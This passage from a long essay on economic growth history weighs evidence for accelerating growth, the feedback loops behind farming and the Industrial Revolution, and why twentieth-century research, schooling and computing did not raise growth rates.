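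Davidson thinks the theory can explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed, once it allows for falling birth rates. A rising share of people working in research could have made up for slower population growth. This explanation seems better than treating the past century as bad luck. It means that B = 0.55 describes an economy in which higher output could increase the population. The estimate would become relevant again if higher output could increase the number of workers in some other way, but the model can't predict when that will happen.

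### Was growth speeding up before industry?

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that there was a long accelerating trend. He accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but a one-off change would also explain that. Kremer's theory says growth had already been speeding up for thousands of years, so only pre-industrial data can distinguish the two explanations, and those are the worst data. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

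He also ran a regression like Kremer's on the population data up to 1700. The exponent came out between −0.2 and 0.5, so steady exponential growth fits those data too. Similarly, in the smoothed series of Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues, population grew about 1.2 times as fast between 700 and 200 BCE as between 1100 and 1680 CE, although the later period includes the Black Death.

Garfinkel leans towards the view that the economy went through a "phase transition" from slow to fast growth in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. On this view, some barrier fell or some new feedback loop started. He says most prominent economic historians see it this way.

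In a reply to the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. But he thought dropping them changes little, because they include evidence both for and against a smooth acceleration. He prefers the smooth trend because it needs fewer adjustable numbers than three separate exponentials and fits better after 1500, when the data are best. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same over that period. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also gave the population of Europe and Asia a one-time boost.

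Christiano's best argument that growth sped up uses rough totals. If the economy grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have made it about 13,000 times as large. But the population rose only about 50-fold in that earlier period, from 4 million to about 200 million in Roman times, so growth must have sped up at some point. Christiano also showed that this argument is fragile. If the figure for the year 1 is too low, and the economy only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth over the earlier 10,000 years, which is not clearly different from 50-fold given the errors in the data.

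Roodman replied that Garfinkel should have focused on whether B is above 0, but had mostly tested whether it equals 1. Growth with B at 0.55 also reaches infinity in finite time. Roodman is right about this, but B may still have been 0 before 1700, since Garfinkel's range includes 0 and ends just below 0.55. Roodman was open to the idea that growth speeds up in episodes, but added that this would not make the future any calmer. Hanson's model is built on episodes, and growth in it still heads for infinity if each revolution keeps bringing on a faster one.

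Garfinkel largely agreed with that last point. He thought that if growth has jumped twice, it is more likely than not to jump at least once more, though this is no guide to when. The two views differ more on what would cause the next jump. If there is one long trend, growth should pick up again as the economy gets larger, without a new kind of loop. If there were separate transitions, the next one needs a new cause. The slowdown since the 1960s fits the idea of separate transitions better.

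### How sudden were the earlier changes?

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* uses estimates of world output to check how much warning came before earlier changes in growth. It looks at whether output had already doubled at least once in 4n years or less before it doubled in n years. If it had not, growth sped up very abruptly.

There are only two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE, although every earlier doubling had taken more than 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, and every doubling before that had probably taken more than 24,000 years, though records from that time are sparse. Both exceptions happened as farming spread. The Industrial Revolution is not an exception, because each faster doubling followed one that was not much slower. Hanson likewise found that the change to farming was sharp and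 the change to industry gradual.

World output has already doubled in about 15 years, so a doubling in eight years would not be abrupt by this test. Only a doubling in less than four years, without a doubling of intermediate length first, would add a third case. If the next change resembles the industrial one, people should see a decade or so of unusually fast growth before anything explosive, but they might not if it resembles the change to farming. One example of each is too few to show which is more likely.

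### A base rate

The simplest estimate comes from counting past transitions. There have been two in about 10,000 years, or one every 5,000 years on average. If the next is equally likely to start in any year, the chance that it starts by 2100 is about 1.5%.

Counting doublings of output instead of years gives a very different answer. Output rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, which is about 15.5 doublings. There were two transitions in that period, or about one every eight doublings. At 3% growth, the world economy will double about three more times by 2100, so the chance of another transition by then is about a third.

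This figure is probably too high, because it is measured from the start of farming and leaves out the long hunting era before it. With that era included, Hanson's modes add up to about 26 doublings.

| What is counted | Rate so far | Next 10 years | Next 25 years | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years since farming began | 2 in 10,000 years | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Doublings since 10,000 BCE | 2 in 15.5 doublings | 5% | 13% | 34% |
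| Doublings since two million years ago | 2 in 26 doublings | 3% | 8% | 22% |

Doublings of output seem a better unit than years. A thousand years of early farming changed the economy less than the past thirty years have, so there was less opportunity for a new kind of growth to appear. Christiano similarly suggests that the wait for the next acceleration should depend on how fast the economy is already growing. He adds that several decades of slowing growth should lower the estimate somewhat. Those decades matter more when measured in doublings, because the three doublings since 1960 count as much as about 2,700 years of farming.

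However, two events are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the last row uses the right unit, a standard 95% range for its 2100 figure is 3% to 58%.

The percentages also cover transitions with any cause, including AI. The chance that something else starts a new era first must be lower, and it shrinks further if human-level machine intelligence is close. If such intelligence is ten years away, the last row gives about a 3% chance of any transition before then. This low starting probability does not rule out a particular candidate, but the case for one needs direct evidence about it.

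### Why total output can't identify the loop

Long-run output statistics show that the growth rate can jump by a large factor, but not which feedback loop will cause the next jump. More data of the same kind would not help much in identifying that loop.

Roodman's equations show why very different feedback loops can produce the same curve of world output. He describes an economy with four inputs that can grow: technology, machines, people and skills. Each adds to output and receives a share of it in return. As growth speeds up, all four accelerate sharply at the same time, and total output behaves almost like a single quantity that drives its own growth. He can therefore model world history with one series of numbers.

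Population growth and economic growth were nearly the same thing for most of history, so the old data can't separate their effects. AI Impacts found a trend much like Roodman's in DeLong's figures, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.75, but could not tell whether growth had depended on the size of the economy or on the number of people. The difference matters because if growth depended on the number of people, acceleration should have stopped when birth rates fell, as it did.

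In Hanson's model, a new growth mode exists on a small scale long before it affects total output, and it is already growing at roughly its later speed. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Hanson suggests looking for causes among such activities, so candidates for the next mode would be small today and growing much faster than everything else. An industry that makes up one ten-thousandth of world output and doubles every two years would be as large as the rest of the economy in about 29 years. It would be noticeable well before then, because at a tenth of the economy it would already add about four percentage points to world growth.

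There is usually at least one industry growing that fast. But as Hanson notes, almost all such industries slow down as the size of the economy around them limits their growth. Identifying the rare exception requires knowing what an industry needs to keep growing and whether its own output can supply it.

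## Farming and industry: the two loops that changed the growth rate

Farming and industry each began as a small part of the economy and used its own output to grow. Grain fed the people who planted more grain, and coal powered the pumps that let miners reach more coal. Both loops ran for a long time before the whole economy's growth rate changed.

### How farming fed itself

The millet farmers of northern China left one of the clearest records. Wild grasses scatter their seeds when ripe, so people who harvest them collect more of the seeds that stay on the plant. Resowing those seeds over many generations makes the crop easier to gather, and its seed heads grow larger too. *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* (Stevens, Zhuang and Fuller, 2024) dates this change in the two local millets to between 8300 and 4300 BC. It estimates that the change raised yields by 546% in one millet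 and 1,180% in the other, though some of the underlying figures are for rice.

Better crops supported larger villages. Before 5000 BC the largest covered 10 to 12 hectares, with perhaps 50 people per hectare. By about 4000 BC the largest covered 15 to 70 hectares, and by 2000 BC some covered hundreds of hectares. Villagers kept pigs, which ate millet and, in at least one place, probably manured the millet fields. A village could farm the land within about three kilometres, enough to feed some 2,000 people. When its population outgrew that land, some villagers left to clear fields elsewhere, which put more millet under cultivation.

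*Human-Plant Coevolution* models farming as a loop in which people help plants grow and the plants, after a delay, become more useful to people. The delay was long in northern China, where most of the population growth came after 5000 BC, more than 3,000 years after domestication began. In Kyushu, in southern Japan, population growth changed only about a century after rice farming began, according to *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models*. Rice was already domesticated when it reached Japan from the mainland, so farmers there could skip the slow process of domestication, as in other cases of catch-up growth.

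People domesticated plants independently in at least eleven regions, and the earliest domestic cereals are 11,000 to 12,000 years old, according to *Let's go fishing*. Some people were already gathering, and perhaps tending, wild cereals before the last ice age ended. The similar dates of the first domesticated plants suggest a shared cause. The warmer, steadier climate after the ice age is an obvious candidate, but archaeologists disagree on the explanation.

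### Did farming speed up population growth?

Judging by their cemeteries, farmers had many more children than foragers. The share of young people among the skeletons rises abruptly when farming arrives, and *When the world's population took off* attributes this to about two extra births per woman. If children had survived as often as before, the population would have grown by around 1.5% a year and doubled in less than 50 years.

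Growth that fast did not last. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly) estimates population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period. It calculates that the foragers of Wyoming and Colorado increased by 0.04% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, doubling about every 1,700 years. Europe's early farmers increased at the same rate. If farmers did have two extra births each, deaths must have risen almost as much. In these calculations, even a rise from 4.11 to 4.15 births per woman doubles the growth rate.

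So farming populations did not grow faster than the foragers of their own time, but both probably grew faster than people had during the ice age. DeLong (2026), in *Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, guesses that there were 10,000 people 75,000 years ago, 5 million people 10,000 years ago, and 500 million people 400 years ago. On these figures, population doubled about every 7,200 years before farming and every 1,400 years after it began, a fivefold acceleration. Hanson's figure of 250-fold is larger because he compares farming with the average growth rate over the previous two million years.

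The better climate may have started this acceleration, and farming may have kept it going. Growth of 0.04% a year multiplies a population by 55 in 10,000 years, and wild food could hardly have fed that many people. The land around a millet village could support about 70 people per square kilometre, whereas most foragers needed more than a square kilometre each.

*Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* (Lima, Gayo and colleagues, 2024) uses radiocarbon data to date the main rise in population in eight regions.

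| Region | Population starts to rise (years ago) | Main shift to a higher level (years ago) | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 12,000 | 10,440 | 1,560 |
| Europe | 8,200 | 6,390 | 1,810 |
| East Asia | 8,000 | 5,700 | 2,300 |
| South America | about 7,000 | 4,500 | 2,500 |
| West Africa | 6,600 | 3,900 | 2,700 |
| North America | 5,100 | 2,700 | 2,400 |
| South Africa | 4,500 | 2,600 | 1,900 |
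| Australia | 4,300 | 2,300 | 2,000 |

The method allows only one break per region, so the date it gives falls somewhere within a gradual climb. Australia had one too, although people there lived by foraging.

Within each climb, growth came in waves that lasted 365 years on average. Lima and colleagues found that growth during a wave first sped up as the population rose and then slowed, as it did in the industrial era. They take this as evidence of a loop between population and technology. But they analysed only stretches of unbroken growth, which have to begin and end with growth near zero, and they smoothed the data over 200 years. Almost any surge would therefore have this shape, whatever caused it.

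Many waves ended in decline. Europe had about 720 years of growth after farming arrived and then nearly a thousand years of little change, according to *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*. EARTH Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe* describes booms and busts in 10 of 12 European regions, with some populations falling by 30 to 60%. In the central Mediterranean, the population rose for about 600 years and then fell for about a thousand, according to *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*.

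Freeman, Gil and colleagues (2024), in *A model of long-term population growth*, offer an explanation for the waves. In their model,

population growth rate = r − S × p / K

Here p is the population, K measures how much food the area can yield, S measures the disadvantages of living together in larger groups, and r is the maximum growth rate. Growth slows as p rises. When growth falls below what people will tolerate, they adopt a more demanding technique, such as irrigation, which raises K and starts another wave of growth. The waves stop when no further technique is available. If the harm people do to their food supply is delayed, the population overshoots and then falls, and it falls further after a bigger improvement in technique.

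A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* pointed out a weakness in all the radiocarbon evidence. When people change how they live, they also change what they leave behind, so more dated remains need not mean more people.

### Coal, engines, iron and science

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine, in use from 1712, pumped water out of mines. It burned so much coal that it was economical mainly at coal mines, where fuel was almost free. Pumping let miners dig deeper and sell more coal. Cheap coal helped ironmasters make more iron, and better ironworking gave engine builders more accurate cylinders and stronger boilers. Railways, which used both iron and engines, then carried coal to places that had been too expensive to supply. As engines improved, more businesses used them, and the larger market gave engine builders more reason to keep improving them.

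The industrial feedback loop worked slowly. According to Crafts (2003), *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, the coal that engines needed to do the same amount of work fell from 30 pounds in Newcomen's engines to 12.5 in the engine James Watt patented in 1769, 5 in the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 in the early twentieth. In the United States, the cost of steam power fell by just over 80% between the 1820s and the 1890s, or by half about every 30 years.

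A second loop ran between workshops and science, in which craftsmen gave scientists a problem and the answer made the craftsmen's work more productive. In the early nineteenth century, Cornish mines used high-pressure engines before anyone could properly explain why they saved coal. The French engineer Sadi Carnot began to work out the theory in 1824 by asking how much work an engine could get from heat. After physicists completed the theory around 1850, engineers put much more effort into raising the pressure. The maximum pressure in textile mills rose from 60 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 200 in 1900.

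### The delay before British growth sped up

Steam did not supply as much power as water in Britain until 1830, six decades after Watt's patent. At that time, steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) gives growth figures for the whole economy. Total factor productivity, in the table below, is the part of output that the amounts of labour, capital and land do not explain.

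| Period | Growth of output per year | Growth of output per worker | Growth of total factor productivity | Steam's contribution to growth of output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770–1800 | 1.2% | 0.43% | 0.32% | 0.01 points (1760–1800) |
| 1800–1830 | 1.6% | 0.31% | 0.38% | 0.02 points |
| 1830–1860 | 2.3% | 0.92% | 0.64% | 0.20 points (1830–1850), 0.41 points (1850–1870) |

Crafts's 2003 paper puts the lag between Watt's engine and its main effect on growth at about 80 years, while the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), puts it at about 100. The lag was long partly because the fast-changing industries were small. Textiles, metals and machine-making still employed only 13.4% of workers in 1851, and farming and most services apart from transport had hardly changed.

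An earlier sign of change was that population grew faster without wages falling. Population grew by about 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770 and by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. In earlier centuries, growth above about 0.5% would have pushed wages down. Crafts calculates that the extra people alive in 1820 would once have reduced wages by about a quarter. Instead, real earnings rose by 12% between 1770 and 1820.

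Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, find that growth started even earlier. Plague halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose because each remaining worker had more land. Wages fell again as the population recovered, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Later in the seventeenth century, wages were higher than the old pattern would predict for a population of that size. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by 2% per decade until 1800 and by 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860.

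Other estimates differ. The economic historian Gregory Clark's figures imply that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Stephen Broadberry and others estimate that British output per person rose slowly from 1270.

Bouscasse and colleagues also find that much of the faster output growth after 1760 came from land becoming less important in production. Growing firewood or feeding horses takes a lot of land, but mining coal takes very little. In Crafts's figures, rents fell from 21.8% of national income in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860.

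In Erdil and Besiroglu's growth condition, the share of production from reproducible inputs (people and machines) therefore rose from 78% to 91.5%. If returns to research were the same then as they are now, the sum that must exceed 1 for growth to speed up rose from 1.10 to 1.24. In practice, the loop through population was slow. In England, a doubling of income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade.

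### Why industry took off

The leading explanations of the Industrial Revolution concern the conditions that made many inventions possible or profitable, and hardly any historian gives the main credit to one invention.

Kenneth Pomeranz argues that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as Britain in 1750 and just as short of land. In his account, Britain escaped the land shortage because it had coal near its industries and could import cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas, where enslaved people did much of the work. The falling importance of land after 1760 fits this account well, but the account doesn't explain why productivity began to grow around 1600. Steam contributed very little before 1830, but this is a weaker objection because people had long burned coal for heat.

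Robert Allen argues that labour was expensive in Britain and coal was cheap, so a machine that used coal to save labour could be profitable there but not elsewhere. High wages can't have been enough without cheap coal, since English wages were also high after the Black Death and productivity did not grow. Some historians dispute that spinners, whose work the first machines replaced, were well paid.

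According to Bouscasse and colleagues, productivity had been growing for almost a century by the time of the Glorious Revolution of 1688. Institutional explanations usually begin with that revolution, which strengthened Parliament against the king and arguably made property and lending safer. The new institutions may have helped growth continue, but something else must have started it. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest that the cause may have been the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, printing and the spread of literacy, or the expansion of foreign trade.

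Joel Mokyr explains the Industrial Revolution mainly by culture and accumulated knowledge. In his account, educated Europeans came to believe that people could understand nature and put it to use, and they shared what they learned. Earlier inventions had tended not to lead to further ones because nobody knew why they worked. Crafts agrees with Mokyr that the key feature of the Industrial Revolution was that innovation did not fizzle out. People went on to make many small improvements to the breakthroughs. Half of the most important British patents of 1702 to 1841 date from before 1795, but half of all patents in that period came after 1823. The early textile machines owed little to science, which is a difficulty for the scientific part of Mokyr's account.

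Oded Galor and David Weil's unified growth theory, published in 2000, uses one model to explain the long stagnation, the take-off and the later fall in birth rates. As in Kremer's loop, a larger population improves technology faster. Educated people cope better with rapid technological change, so parents gain more from educating their children when technology changes quickly. At first, rising income lets parents both have more children and educate them better. Eventually the return on education is high enough that they choose to have fewer children and spend more on each. Those children improve technology even faster, and because there are fewer of them, population growth no longer uses up the gains.

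In this model, slow progress builds up until the economy passes a threshold, so a take-off needs no outside trigger. This explains why a take-off might come eventually, but not why it came in Britain around 1800. Early British factories also employed many people with little schooling, and education became important to industry only later.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. A reply under *Does economic history point toward a singularity* described the problem as having "way too many stories". It is harder to tell which conditions mattered if Britain needed many of them.

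Some people conclude that the next change in growth may not come from a single invention either. It might come, for example, from a way of governing or funding research that rewards long-term innovation much more strongly. This is a good reason to be cautious about any candidate that depends on one device. But a change in growth can still depend on a technology that didn't start it. Steam did little for growth before 1830, yet Britain could hardly have built its railways and later factories using only wood, wind and water.

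### Surges that faded

Local surges of growth were common before 1800. Lima and colleagues identified a total of 60 waves across eight regions. Historians also know of several much richer episodes that looked for a time like the start of lasting growth.

Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), Chinese farmers planted fast-ripening rice, the population roughly doubled to more than 100 million, and merchants used paper money. Ironworks burned coal and, by one well-known but disputed estimate, produced several times as much iron in 1078 as Britain did in 1750. In 1127 invaders from the north captured the capital and the region that supplied its iron, and by 1279 the Mongols had conquered the rest of the country.

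China later had long periods of peace without a second take-off, so conquest can't be the whole explanation. The historian Mark Elvin suggested that farming had nearly reached the limit of traditional methods, and that labour had become so cheap that labour-saving machines weren't worth building.

The Dutch Republic was the richest country in Europe per person for much of the seventeenth century, with peat and wind for power, efficient ships and cheap credit. Its growth stalled from about the 1670s. England and France restricted Dutch trade and fought the Republic at sea and on land, and the wars left heavy debts and taxes. Easily dug peat was running out, and the country had little coal of its own. The Republic had high wages, secure property, colonies and a lively scientific culture, so even together those advantages did not guarantee an industrial revolution. Coal is the most obvious thing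 the Republic lacked, though it was also much smaller than Britain.

Such a surge could last a long time without being a new growth mode. In the model of Bouscasse and colleagues, population catches up so slowly that a few centuries of modest productivity growth can make wages several times higher than at other times. If productivity then stops growing, wages fall back over several more centuries. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* adds that a plague, an invasion or a new technique often arrived before the population could catch up. Some gains, such as Roman aqueducts and cheap pottery, could also survive after food per person returned to its old level.

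The gains from early surges were easier to lose. In the interview *Whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*, the historian Ian Morris gives the example of Sungir, near Moscow, where hunter-gatherers buried their dead with thousands of handmade beads around 32,000 BC. This way of life ended there, and nobody nearby carried it on. Morris thinks later collapses were larger and more abrupt, but recovery was faster because some regions always escaped. People across the world could copy the methods behind a modern surge before it ended.

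Lasting changes in the growth rate can seem more or less rare depending on how one counts them. DeLong guesses that technology improved per century by less than 3% before 800, 8% until 1600, 20% until 1775, and 80% until 1875, and has improved by about 2% per year since then. By this count, growth has sped up four times since 800, though the last three changes could be separate events or parts of one long industrial transition.

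### What to expect of a new candidate

Farming and industry both made the economy less dependent on land. Farmers got far more food from the same land than foragers could, and coal replaced fuel and fodder that took land to grow. The closest modern equivalent would be a loop that eases the shortage of labour.

Both loops also took a long time to affect overall growth. Population growth in the eight regions took 1,560 to 2,700 years to reach its main shift, long enough for roughly one to one and a half doublings at the rate Zahid and colleagues measured. British output doubled two to two and a half times in the 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent. At today's 3% growth, one to two and a half doublings would take about 25 to 60 years. These lags measure somewhat different things, so the similarity may be a coincidence. If the pattern does hold, a loop that will change world growth by 2050 or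 2060 should already be running somewhere on a small scale.

A candidate feedback loop might be faster if it can spread without new inventions, as rice farming did in Kyushu. It would be slower if other industries had to change first, as steam needed better boilers, railways and a theory of heat.

Two cases are a poor basis for general rules. Farming began separately in eleven or more regions, which suggests it was likely to begin somewhere once the climate allowed it. Industrialization began independently only once, and other countries then copied it, so nobody can check whether a country with Britain's coal or its laws, but not both, would have done as well.

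## Strong loops since 1900 that did not speed up growth

Feedback loops in farming and industry changed the growth rate, but several loops in the twentieth century apparently did not. Research, schooling, computing and management all improved greatly after 1900, and growth helped pay for each improvement. Yet output per person in the richest economies kept growing at about 2% a year. Several candidates for a new era would improve the same inputs again, so it matters why growth did not speed up the first time.

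### Twenty-three times the research

Richer countries spend more on research, and research makes them richer. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the equation that economists use to test this loop:

productivity growth = research productivity × number of researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) applied it to US data. According to an OECD chapter, they divided research spending by scientists' wages rather than counting researchers. The result is the number of scientists the money could have hired if none of it had been spent on equipment.

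The number of "effective researchers" in the United States rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Productivity growth fell by almost half over the same period, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. At that pace, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in narrower fields. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and research productivity against heart disease and various cancers fell by factors of 1.2 to 25.

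These figures also imply steeply diminishing returns. Research productivity in the whole economy fell by about 5.1% a year while technology improved by about 1.6% a year, so each 1% improvement made further research about 3.1% less productive. This 3.1 is 1 − φ in growth theory's idea equation, with λ set to 1. Its inverse is 0.32, the figure Erdil and Besiroglu use for the American economy, so doubling research effort supports about a third of a doubling in technology.

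### Does the result depend on the measure?

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) object that nobody knows what counts as one idea. If each idea in chip design adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because a chip now gains far more transistors in a year than it did in 1971. They also point out that Bloom et al. switch between the two definitions, using percentages for chips and crops but added years of life for medicine.

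Bloom and his co-authors replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that exponential growth is getting harder to sustain however an idea is defined. This reply seems right for the question of a new growth era, since an era is defined by its percentage growth rate.

A second objection is that total factor productivity measures technology poorly. By this measure, American technology got about 2% worse between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields rose by 16%. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, though its income per person had doubled. Guzey and colleagues conclude that the statistic is useless for measuring innovation, partly because it leaves out most of the value of free services such as search engines and Wikipedia.

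Official growth figures could be missing some of the internet's value. In one thought experiment, readers choose between a $200,000 salary without the internet and $100,000 with it. For anyone who prefers the second, the internet has at least doubled the value of their income over about 30 years. If it had exactly doubled that value for everyone, true growth would have been about 2.3 percentage points a year higher than the official figure, bringing it to a little over 4% per person. That would be a major correction, but growth would still be less than half of the 9% threshold. For researchers to be as productive as they were in the 1930s, true productivity growth would have to be about 41 times the official figure. Even Guzey and colleagues, who list reasons why the 18-fold figure for chips might be too high, think it implausible that the effort needed for each doubling stayed constant.

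The newest objection separates finding ideas from turning them into growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, linked American patents to census records of every private firm with employees from 1977 to 2021. Firms' research spending roughly tripled, while sales per worker kept growing at about the same rate, as in other data. But patents per dollar of research rose, as did counts that give weight only to patents cited by other firms or to breakthroughs. A firm that doubled its research spending typically got about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 40% more by the 2010s.

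Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also tended to raise their sales per worker faster, and this link did not weaken. The growth not explained by patents fell, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues say market structure and regulation are among the things that might hold growth back, and suggest that firms may be gaining less from one another's ideas. Patents cover only some ideas, and firms' reasons for patenting change, but a surge in worthless patents should have weakened the link with growth.

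If this account is correct, steep diminishing returns to research are not inevitable, and a loop that produced more research might do better than the figure of 0.32 implies. It would still have to overcome whatever has been slowing growth. On either account, research has tripled since the 1970s without making the economy grow faster.

### More schooling and higher test scores

Research spending buys the time of people with roughly existing human abilities. Improving those abilities might have a larger effect, and people also tried that in the twentieth century.

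Education is also a loop, because educated workers produce more, and richer parents and governments pay for more schooling. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008) that Americans born around 1950 spent about six more years in school than those born in the 1870s. Robert Barro and Jong-Wha Lee estimate that the average adult worldwide had about three years of schooling in 1950 and almost eight in 2010.

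A year of school raises a person's earnings by very roughly 8%. Six extra years would then make workers about 60% more productive. Spread over 75 years, that gain comes to 0.6% a year, a substantial part of 2% growth. This growth can't continue indefinitely, because people have only so many years to spend in school. American schooling already rose much more slowly for those born after 1950.

Schooling also takes time away from discovery. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that as knowledge accumulated, inventors were older at their first invention and worked in larger teams. Part of the extra education may only have brought each generation up to the point where the last one stopped.

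Scores on intelligence tests rose as well, a trend called the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Test publishers set the average score at 100 and periodically reset it because people keep getting more questions right. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015) combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries, going back to 1909, and found that full-scale IQ rose by 2.8 points a decade. The gains were about twice as large on abstract puzzles as on tests of vocabulary and knowledge.

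These numbers are hard to take at face value. An average person of 1910 would score around 70 today, near the level at which doctors diagnose intellectual disability. About one person in 740 scores above 145. If everyone's ability had risen by 28 points over the century, one person in eight would now be as able as that one in 740 used to be, so such people would be nearly a hundred times as common. If discovery depended on them, one would expect a noticeable increase in discoveries.

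Flynn attributed the rise in scores to modern life, which he thought trained people to think in abstract categories. Someone in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the test gives credit for saying that both are mammals. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2004) compared generations in five sets of test results and found that people with the same underlying ability would get different scores depending on when they took the test, which suggests that the scores are not directly comparable.

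Some of the gain is probably real, however. A lack of iodine in the womb damages the brain. James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil (2017) estimate that the arrival of iodised salt in the United States in the 1920s raised IQ by about 15 points in the quarter of the population with the least iodine in its diet, enough to account for roughly a decade of the national rise. Schooling also raises scores, by one to five points for each year of schooling according to a review by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), so the test gains and the extra education are partly the same improvement and should not be counted twice.

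The gains have stopped in some places. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found that the test scores of Norwegian conscripts rose until the generation born in 1975 and then fell. The same rise and fall appeared between brothers, so the cause must be environmental, not a change in which families had children.

The lack of a growth effect is only limited evidence about deliberate enhancement, because even a real gain in ability of this size would have been too small to see in the growth statistics. If every point were a real gain and made workers 1% more productive, a 28-point rise would make them about 32% more productive, adding less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth over the century. The Flynn effect is therefore a poor test of whether abler people produce more. It is better evidence about speed, because an improvement of seven points per generation is too slow to matter much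 for the growth rate even if all of it is real. To speed up growth, genetic enhancement would have to be much faster and would have to raise the abilities that discovery depends on, which the test gains may largely have missed.

### Chips that help to design chips

Computing had a much shorter cycle. Engineers drew the circuits of the first microprocessors largely by hand, which was possible with a few thousand transistors but would not be with a billion. From the 1980s, engineers increasingly described what a circuit should do, and software running on existing chips placed the components and checked the design for errors. Computers also control the machines that print the circuits. Each generation of chips thus helped to make the next about two years later, and transistor density grew by a steady 35% a year for more than four decades.

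The loop in which better chips aid research on chips had unusually weak diminishing returns. Bloom and colleagues estimate that each 1% gain in chip density made this research only 0.2% less productive, compared with 3.1% for technology in general, so doubling research effort supported about five doublings of density. By Ord's condition for a single field that improves itself, progress would have exploded if better chips had supplied all the research effort. But much of the effort came from people, whose numbers (or cost) had to rise 18-fold to keep density growing at the same rate. Replacing those people with machines would have made this an AI feedback loop.

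For a long time the wider economy showed little sign of this. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Growth in American output per hour then rose from 1.5% a year in 1974–1995 to 2.8% in 1995–2004, before falling to 1.3% in 2005–2015 (Syverson 2017). Much of the speed-up came at first from making computers and from other firms buying them, and later from industries such as retailing that had reorganised around them.

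The surge added about 1.3 percentage points a year for nine years, leaving output per hour about 12% higher than it would otherwise have been. That gain, from one of the fastest loops in industrial history, was about a fifth of the extra 58% needed to double output in eight years.

Computing's small share of the economy largely explains this. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, quoted by Guzey and colleagues, note that the information sector has made up about 4 or 5% of American output for 35 years. If an industry with a 4% share improves by 25% a year, it adds one percentage point to growth. At that rate, raising growth from 3% to 9% would take a share of about 24%. Computing never got near that because, as it became cheaper, people bought far more of it but did not spend a larger share of their money on it.

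Free services make the share look smaller than it should, but they probably don't explain why growth slowed again after 2004. Syverson calculates that the slowdown cost the United States about $3 trillion a year by 2015, well above most estimates of what the internet is worth to its users. Growth also slowed in dozens of other countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that used information technology heavily.

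### Growth by constant amounts

The surge of 1995 to 2004 looks like a brief return to normal if one expects productivity to grow by a constant percentage each year. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) argue in *Is Growth Additive?* that it instead grows by a constant amount, like a savings account that pays interest only on the original deposit.

If American total factor productivity is set at 1 in 1947, by one estimate it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. The table compares this with productivity that keeps growing at its initial rate of 2.5% a year.

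| Year | Level, constant amounts | Growth rate, constant amounts | Level at a constant 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.0 | 2.5% | 1.0 |
| 1967 | 1.5 | 1.7% | 1.6 |
| 1987 | 2.0 | 1.25% | 2.7 |
| 2007 | 2.5 | 1.0% | 4.4 |
| 2027 | 3.0 | 0.8% | 7.2 |

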